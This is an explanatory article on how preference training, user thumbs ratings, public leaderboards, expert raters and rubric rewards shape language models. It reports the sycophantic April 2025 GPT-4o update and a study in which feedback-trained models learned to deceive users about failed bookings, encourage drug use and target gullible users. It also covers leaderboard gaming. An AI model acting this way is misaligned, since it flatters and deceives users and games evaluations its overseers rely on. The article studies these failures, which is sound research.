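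With open models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average. Models that companies had already tuned heavily gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose from. The open models also made about one more checkable claim per conversation. Across prompting strategies, replies with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few participants could have checked many claims.

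These figures do not measure the effect of preference training, because raters in ordinary RLHF don't report whether an answer changed their minds and may mark down an answer for being pushy. But the persuasive replies resemble the open-access argument that Wen and colleagues describe, which convinced an evaluator with a string of statistics that nobody had time to check.

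## What happened when products and leaderboards followed users' votes?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also relied on users' reactions when deciding to launch it.

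### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave more detail and was less certain about the cause.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

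A new signal can change what a model learns even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores the correction of the blood-pressure patient's mistake 1 point above the agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. With invented weights, the combined reward would be:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs | Correction's lead |
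|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 |

The agreeing answer comes out ahead once thumbs have more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI believes something similar happened with GPT-4o. In its early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and users' thumbs ratings probably worsened the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither explanation mentions a test of the model retrained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

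OpenAI is more definite about what happened before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some "expert testers" said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, so they were not domain experts in most of the subjects users ask about. But they spent significant time with the model, unlike most users who click a thumb to rate a response.

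OpenAI launched the update because users reacted positively to it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training because it measured much the same thing. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will produce more flattery, and a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

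OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests looked good, and that it planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first explanation, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users find out that they got bad advice, as the shopping customers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a patient who stopped taking the tablets could remain satisfied for years.

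### Training on simulated thumbs

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

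Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
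| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| The user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

At first the model behaved almost entirely safely, apart from some of its advice on harmful choices and a tendency to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Subject knowledge would not have protected users in the booking conversations, because they couldn't see that the tool had failed.

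Not everyone would give a thumbs-up for encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first kind of conversation with only 2% of users responding that way. The model learned to encourage those users to take drugs and continued to give the others suitable advice. It could distinguish the two groups because the background information described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The effect persisted when the researchers used descriptions that did not call the users gullible.

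Training on user approval can favor harmful answers for this small group even when the other 98% prefer honest ones, because the model can give each group different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2% approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the groups, its best policy is to always be honest, which gets 79.0% approval. If it can, its best policy is to encourage only the vulnerable users, which gets 80.2%. The second policy would look slightly better in an A/B test.

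Standard tests could miss the problem too. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often did not change the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. Mixing in human preference data about safety did little to reduce it, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

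The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. It shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues argue that users are more exposed to this kind of targeting than paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were an exception, since they judged replies in their own conversations.

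### A public vote

Chatbot Arena, the public site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. The models are anonymous, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote directly. Voters can declare a tie, and the site does not require them to know anything about the subject.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This is better than counting wins, which would favor language models that mostly faced weak opponents. The scores use roughly the same scale as Elo ratings, so a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the operators' "ultimate end-to-end metric" as human satisfaction, which is a measure of rated quality in the terms used earlier.

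In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, says that users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one people could use. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Willison also quoted a podcast interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the released version ranked lower because it lacked this tuning.

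The released version came 255th out of 422 in the general ranking that Arena (2026) published on 18 November 2026. Most of the models above it are newer, but at least a dozen have names dated before April 2025, including two versions of GPT-4o from 2024. The customised version had come second, which suggests that tuning a model for voters can raise its rank considerably. Nobody in this episode checked whether the customised version's answers were less accurate, so the difference in rank doesn't show that voters were wrong to like it.

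### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had also tested many other versions on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models there in the month before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, with public votes in place of the reward model.

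If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the expected result is:

```
expected best score = average score + c × standard deviation
```

Here c depends on the number of versions and is about 1.5 for 10, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. The first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the gain depends mainly on how much the versions are assumed to differ.

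Arena's operators replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. They estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would yield a gain of only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Chance alone would produce a gain of roughly this size. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would appear about 14 points better than average.

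New votes remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from real differences between the versions. The operators consider this a benefit because they think a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but the votes only show which version voters like best. If Meta's 27 versions differed mainly in how friendly or agreeable they were, voters could have selected the most agreeable one, and more votes would only have made that choice more certain.

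Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the live site. In the first, they entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. As the operators pointed out, the margins of error (about 20 points each way) overlap, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the second, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, although the margins still overlap slightly.

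Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site was showing one of them to voters too rarely, and the operators were defending their own site. The operators said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They promised to label scores "provisional" after heavy private testing until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison was disappointed that their first responses did not address the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the winner. The provisional label addresses the luck in a winning score but does not remove that incentive.

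Companies can also train on prompts and votes from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received about 19% of its data and OpenAI about 20%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. The site's operators replied that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. The result does suggest that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without becoming much better in general.

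### Adjusting for style

Arena can also calculate scores with "style control", a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. As in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of raters' choices, the general approach is to add measurable features to the Bradley-Terry formula. An adjustment for length alone would replace the difference in scores with:

```
S = (score of A − score of B) + w × (length of A − length of B)
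```

The calculation estimates the weight w and the models' scores together from all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which corresponds to an S of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. A's adjusted lead is then 0.11, so its expected win rate would be about 53% if the answers were equally long.

This makes padding a less effective way to climb the ranking, but it does not correct for answers that are short, plainly formatted and wrong. Like other corrections for length, it can also penalise useful detail. Arena's operators later noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and they introduced a separate control for sentiment. Each adjustment covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, and the accuracy of an answer about blood pressure is much harder to measure than its length.

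### Hard prompts or expert voters?

In November 2025 the site added an "Expert" ranking based on votes on expert-style prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model decides whether each prompt shows expert-style reasoning and knowledge, and about 5.5% qualify. The post mentions no check on the voters' training, and a student could easily have written one of its example prompts, which asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist.

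Later descriptions are less careful. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* refers to "expert users", and a help page from Arena (2026) says that "expert contributors" created the prompts. Experts probably write a larger share of these prompts than of ordinary ones. But someone who asks an expert-level question may be unable to judge the answer, and the voter isn't always the person who asked. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a separate category that counts only votes by the prompt's author, while the overall ranking counts all anonymous votes.

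Counting only votes on expert prompts widened the spread of the top 30 models from 56 points to 84, in equally large samples of votes. Professional translators also saw larger differences between translations than crowdworkers did, but the wider spread on expert prompts could simply be because models differ more on difficult questions.

The order changes too. In data from December 2025, with style control applied, two models that were almost level in general were far apart on expert prompts:

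| | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The general scores imply that Opus would win 49% of comparisons between the two, and the expert scores imply 65%. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than in general. Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts, while the others scored a median of 9 points lower.

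By November 2026, newer models from Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the top 15 places in the general ranking, which the site now presents as a guide to "everyday chat". Opus 4.5 had dropped to 52nd and Grok 4.1 to 65th. They had also swapped places since December, which can easily happen when models are only five points apart.

Some evidence suggests that the expert ranking is closer to professional opinion. LMArena compared it with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which uses experts' judgements. The five models in both rankings came out in the same order, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed places, and their expert scores on Arena differed by only four points. Five models are too few to show that lay votes on hard prompts can replace expert judgements.

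The site also ranks models by field, using another language model to sort the prompts. The blood-pressure question would probably count towards the medical ranking but not the expert one, and the voter could be the patient. When these rankings launched, GPT-4o scored highly in medicine despite its losses on expert prompts. Without knowing who voted, we can't tell whether doctors or patients preferred its medical answers. Scale Labs, which runs a rival site, takes users' most recent job titles from their résumés, so it could compare how doctors and other users vote on medical questions.

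## What do expert raters add, and how can a few of them go further?

A developer who hires doctors to judge medical answers knows who the raters are. By early 2026, hiring expert raters had become a large business. Gold, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported for CNN that Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, was paying its experts more than $1 million a day in total. Some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Software engineers are most in demand, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. An analyst put the whole market at $17 billion or more.

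Alice Chiao, one of Mercor's doctors, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She questions a model as a patient might and as a doctor might, and rewrites answers that seem misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Raters who only choose between two bad answers can't correct them, no matter how many raters there are.

### Selection and pay

For *GDPval*, its benchmark of professional work, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Candidates also needed a record of promotion or professional recognition, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders ranked unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices in writing.

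Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the researchers collected nine per model on each of 220 tasks, or nearly 2,000 per model. That much work may be practical for a test, but InstructGPT's training data came from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 training comparisons at NVIDIA, with less demanding requirements for raters. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. General questions had no such requirement. More than 6,400 people took part, with three to five judging each pair. They could search the web but not use language models.

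Pay for experts varies widely. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, offered $250 an hour to experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects, recruited through Surge AI. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid about $31 an hour to four people with doctorates and one with a master's degree, found on Upwork.

### What experts notice

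Yasunaga and colleagues built a test for reward models that judge answers about images. For questions on specialist subjects and mathematics, they selected answers with the correct final result and asked three experts whether the reasoning was also correct. The experts rejected about 40% of these answers by majority vote. A lay rater with an answer key would probably have accepted most of the rejected answers. The answers came from models available in late 2024, so the share with faulty reasoning may be different now.

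The experts also needed good instructions. In pilot studies, some had objected to trivial or ambiguous points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and improved the instructions in other ways. The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Since each expert gave a yes-or-no verdict, this means that any two experts agreed on average about 74% of the time before the change and 83% after it. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate, since experts who follow the same instructions may overlook the same things.

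What experts are asked to reward matters as well. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of their data and tested whether the models could pick the correct program from a pair. The columns on the right show the results on two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |
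| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |

The reward model trained on software engineers' judgements of code did not come first on either test. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measured only correctness. Chance may also have played a part. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 questions, which would mean that the first and last models were five questions apart.

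Including specialists' labels did not prevent a reward model from favouring longer answers. The model, trained on all the English data from general raters and specialists, preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained only on the other languages, whose raters qualified by being fluent, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. General raters supplied more than half of the English data, so the specialists may not have caused the bias.

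We can't tell from these results whether expert labels train better models than lay labels, because the questions and the amounts of data also differed. A direct test would have lay raters and experts label the same pairs of answers, and train one reward model on each set of labels. Other experts would then judge the answers that each reward model selected.

### How often experts agree

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which seems far better than the values of 0.40 to 0.65 among Xu and colleagues' experts. (The weighting penalises large differences in scores more than small ones.) But they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Their raters scored each pair from −3, if the first answer was much better, to 3, if the second was, with no zero. Suppose that five raters gave these scores:

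```
3,  2,  −1,  −2,  −3
```

The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, here −1, −2 and −3. The pair would therefore count as a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five raters preferred the second.

They also dropped any pair on which the remaining three scores were more than two points apart. Even if three people scored every pair at random, the pairs kept under this rule would show high agreement, with a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The rule would drop 72% of randomly scored pairs, so the share of the real raters' pairs that it dropped would be a better guide to their agreement than the kappa of the pairs it kept.

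Agreement is lower in studies that count all the verdicts. In the finance benchmark *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), two of three senior experts judged each pair of answers without knowing which systems had written them. The two agreed on which answer was better 71% of the time, with ties allowed, and the third expert settled disagreements. On narrower questions, such as whether a source supported a particular claim or an answer met a written criterion, the experts agreed 85–93% of the time.

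The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study also agreed 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings.

Experts can value polish too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in that study and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Clients may reasonably care about a presentation's layout, so the experts were not necessarily wrong to value it. But a developer who wanted training data on accuracy alone would have to ask experts to judge it separately.

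Agreement also depends on how close the answers are in quality. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports that AI research systems wrote in answer to scientific questions, mostly in computer science. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Across six systems, two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs. They agreed on 73% of pairs when the two systems differed greatly in quality, and on 55% when comparing the best two. The researchers counted a pair as a disagreement if only one expert called it a tie. They say that giving half credit for these ties raises the overall figure to 82.9%, but half credit could raise 55% to 77.5% at most, so they must have used a more generous rule.

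Some of the disagreement came from different priorities, as it had among Xu and colleagues' experts. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

### Expertise close to home

A qualification in the right field may still be too broad. Hwang and colleagues had experts choose questions from an existing pool, prioritizing those within their expertise and then those near it. Later, the same experts and a mathematician wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. In both cases, the experts and an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) each marked irrelevant paragraphs in the reports.

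The researchers then showed the experts 151 cases where they had disagreed with the LLM judge, along with the judge's reasons where available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the matter subjective. They kept their own verdict about 15–17% of the time, both on questions from the pool and on questions they had written. They switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often on questions from the pool, and were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written.

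An expert may be right to switch, because the model may have noticed something the expert missed. Switching is a risk if the explanation is convincing but wrong, as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment often were. The evidence is also thin. Five people made all of these decisions, in reports chosen because the experts and the model disagreed about them most. The significance test appears to treat the 151 decisions as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

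For the question about blood-pressure tablets, this suggests hiring cardiologists or family doctors rather than dermatologists. Requiring the right specialty makes suitable experts even scarcer, so developers need ways to use their time well.

### A reliability for each rater and question

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from every comparison as if all raters were equally reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, instead let reliability depend on both the rater and the comparison. Their formula is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, which we can call k:

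```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (r(A) − r(B))))
```

Suppose the answer that corrects the patient's mistake is truly 2 points better than the one that agrees with it. A rater with a k of 1 prefers the correction 88% of the time. At a k of 0.2 this falls to 60%, and at 0 it is 50%, the same as chance. The same cardiologist might have a k of 1 on blood pressure and 0.2 on capital gains tax. The "expertise problem" is choosing raters and comparisons well when nobody knows the values of k.

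Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated raters on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. Each rater was most reliable in one region of the task and became less reliable further away. The table shows the average final score over five runs:

| Choice of rater and comparison | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 | 259 |
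| Most reliable rater for each comparison | 756 | 890 |
| Most reliable rater, favouring comparisons of similar behaviour | 794 | 939 |

The third method avoids comparisons that fall between specialities, where no rater is reliable, and favours those where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Its small advantage over the second method could easily be chance, because scores varied widely between runs, especially in balancing.

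Choosing the right rater made a large difference, but the researchers gave the system the true values of k, which a real developer would not have. They acknowledge this and suggest estimating reliability from how people answer similar questions. They did not test language models.

In the experiments, k was never negative, so even the least reliable simulated rater was no worse than a coin toss. But the hurried lay raters in the blood-pressure example chose the wrong answer 60% of the time, which would require a k of about −0.2.

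### Sending experts the right questions

Even without estimating each person's reliability, a developer can be selective about what experts judge. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and enough money for experts to judge 100 of them. Lay raters are right 90% of the time on 900 everyday questions but only 40% of the time on 100 medical ones, while experts are right 90% of the time on both. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice of questions can matter:

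| Who judges what | Correct labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Lay raters judge everything | 850 |
| Experts judge 100 comparisons at random | 855 |
| Experts judge the 100 medical comparisons | 900 |

With a random choice, experts spend 90 of their 100 judgements on questions that lay raters handle equally well.

The difficulty is finding the right 100. A language model can sort questions by subject, as Arena's does, and would probably recognise that the question about tablets is medical. Another method is to send experts the questions on which lay raters disagree, but this misses questions on which lay raters confidently make the same mistake. If 95% of them choose the wrong answer, their votes look the same as the votes on an easy question that 95% get right.

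### When the majority is wrong

Collecting more lay votes makes a shared mistake more likely to win, as the earlier example of a five-person majority showed. In larger groups the effect is much stronger. Suppose each lay rater has a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer, like the hurried raters in the blood-pressure example, and their errors are independent. The table compares them with raters who are right 60% of the time:

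| Number of raters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

For a majority of 11 raters to be right, at least six must vote correctly, but these raters produce only 4.4 correct votes on average. With 101 raters, the average is about 40 and the majority needs 51, which hardly ever happens. Real raters share beliefs and read the same persuasive sentences, so their errors are not independent, and adding more raters would not make the majority wrong so reliably.

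Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they are right, because two people choosing between two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. Raters who are right 40% of the time agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), and so do raters who are right 60% of the time. Similarly, 82% agreement could mean that each rater is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. A developer who screens raters only for agreement with each other can't distinguish these cases.

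The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, tries to estimate raters' reliability and the correct answers together. A simple version for pairwise comparisons works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice in each comparison as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of comparisons on which they made the provisionally correct choice.
3. Count the votes again, giving each rater a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).
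4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The full method works with probabilities instead of firm verdicts, and can estimate separate rates for different kinds of error.

The weights let a few good raters outvote many poor ones. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, while someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters, but not six. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the answer they rejected.

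This works well if most raters are right more than half the time. If they aren't, the method starts with the wrong answers and uses them to estimate everyone's accuracy. Suppose 101 lay raters, each right 40% of the time, and one doctor, who is right 90% of the time, judge a large set of medical comparisons. The majority is right only 2% of the time, so the doctor agrees with it only about 12% of the time. The method then estimates the doctor's accuracy at 12% and gives the doctor's votes a weight of about −2. The lay raters appear to be right about 60% of the time and get positive weights. So when the doctor votes for the correction, the method counts that vote as evidence for the tapering schedule.

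More votes from the same people can't fix this, because two explanations fit the votes equally well. In the first, the lay raters are right 60% of the time and the doctor 12%. In the second, every correct answer is the opposite of what the first assumes, so the lay raters are right 40% of the time and the doctor 88%. Choosing between them requires information from outside the votes. Wang and colleagues' rule for removing outlying scores has a similar weakness, since it could remove the score of a lone specialist who noticed an error.

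Mixing subjects can also hide the error. If lay raters do well on most questions, the method will correctly rate them as reliable overall, but it will also give their answers heavy weight on the medical questions they usually get wrong. Estimating reliability separately for each subject, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formulation would suggest, solves only part of the problem, because the majority would still supply the provisional answers to medical questions.

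### A few trusted answers

Experts can settle the question by checking a small sample. Suppose doctors who are right 90% of the time judge ten of the medical comparisons. If the majority of 101 lay raters is right 98% of the time, it will agree with the doctors on about nine of the ten. If it is right 2% of the time, it will agree on about one. Ten comparisons are therefore enough to show which explanation is correct. If the lay majority is usually wrong, the developer can discard the lay votes on such questions or collect expert ones instead.

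Measuring individual raters takes more checked answers. On 50 comparisons, a rater who is right 60% of the time will average 30 correct answers, and one who is right 40% of the time will average 20. Luck can easily shift either number by three or four, so a developer would still misjudge some raters.

A small sample can also miss a rare problem. If lay raters are reliable on 95% of medical comparisons and usually wrong on the other 5%, a random sample of ten comparisons will include none from that 5% about 60% of the time. The developer would need a sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Doctors could improve the odds by choosing some of the comparisons themselves, especially on points that patients often misunderstand, such as whether normal blood pressure means they can stop taking their tablets.

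## Can written criteria and automatic checks replace preference votes?

Some tasks need no raters during training because a computer can check the answers. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run tests on a program. Developers can then use a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A common training method for such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose correct answers to a maths problem score 1 and wrong ones score 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more probable, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less probable. Flattery and polish don't affect the reward unless they change the final answer.

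A reward based on an automatic check is only as good as the check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, people approved more of its wrong programs afterward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also points out that a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues' experts, for example, rejected about 40% of answers whose final result was correct.

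The blood-pressure question has no single answer that an automatic check could match. A developer could turn it into a quiz question, such as whether normal readings mean a patient can stop taking the tablets, and reward the answer "no". But a model can have the correct information and still tell a customer the opposite, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant did. The quiz also would not test whether the model warns the patient or suggests seeing a doctor.

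### From criteria to a score

A rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights, can cover more of what matters. Suppose doctors write this one for a patient who describes a cough and chest pain:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises urgent care | +5 |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | +3 |
| Recommends a needless antibiotic | −4 |

An answer can earn at most 8 points. One that advises urgent care but also recommends the antibiotic gets 5 − 4 = 1 point, so its score is 1/8. The doctors write the criteria once, an LLM judge applies them to every answer the model produces, and the score becomes the reward.

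Deciding which criteria belong on the list takes medical knowledge, but someone without it can check whether an answer asks how long symptoms have lasted. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) make it a design rule that a person or model should be able to check each criterion without specialist knowledge. They also treat a verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

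Their formula gives points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting points for committing it. The answer above would score 5/12, and an empty answer would score 4/12 for not recommending the antibiotic. The order of the answers stays the same, which is what matters most when training compares answers to the same prompt.

### Training on rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, contains 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Its purpose was to evaluate models, but Gunjal and colleagues also used it for training. They set aside 1,000 conversations for testing, took 3,500 of the others as training prompts, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters in several ways:

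| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| LLM judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the judge's overall mark raised the score by 7.8 points, and adding a rubric written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1. Using both raised it by 12.0. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones a model wrote from reference answers, so experts may not need to write every criterion if they supply good answers. This may be less true in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

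In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the criteria and gave one mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up weighted criteria, but found that the fixed weights could be brittle. They had less success using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as "contains correct information", which leaves the judge to work out what is correct.

The experiment shows that an LLM judge gives a better training signal when it has criteria to apply. It can't show that rubrics are better than human preference votes, because none of these conditions used votes. In a larger experiment with about 20,000 training prompts, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall marks. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so part of the gain could come from learning to score well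 with that particular judge. A similar experiment in science improved results on multiple-choice questions by up to 7%, which this kind of learning can't easily explain.

### Faults that nothing can offset

Adding up points lets an answer make up for a dangerous mistake with points earned elsewhere. Under the chest pain rubric, an answer that does everything right but recommends the needless antibiotic gets 4/8, while a safe answer that only asks how long the symptoms have lasted gets 3/8.

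To prevent this, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers on safety first, and the one with fewer violations wins. If they tie, the answer with the higher score for accuracy and completeness wins. Bonus points for qualities such as empathy count only if the answers are still tied.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the researchers make the penalty for a violation at least as large as the highest possible score. With invented values:

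```
reward = (accuracy and completeness + bonus, at most 1.2) − 1.2 × safety violations
```

The best possible answer with one violation would then score 0, the same as a safe answer that earned no points at all.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro model wrote the rubrics. Physicians corrected them in batches of 500, and the corrected versions became examples for the next batch, until 96.4% passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 then marked which criteria each answer met, and its marks matched the experts' marks 93.2% of the time.

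Geng and colleagues used these labels to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On a test that physicians had labelled, it identified the better answer in 86.6% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for the model they started from and 76.4% for GPT-5. The new model had an advantage because the researchers produced the test's rubrics in the same way as its training rubrics.

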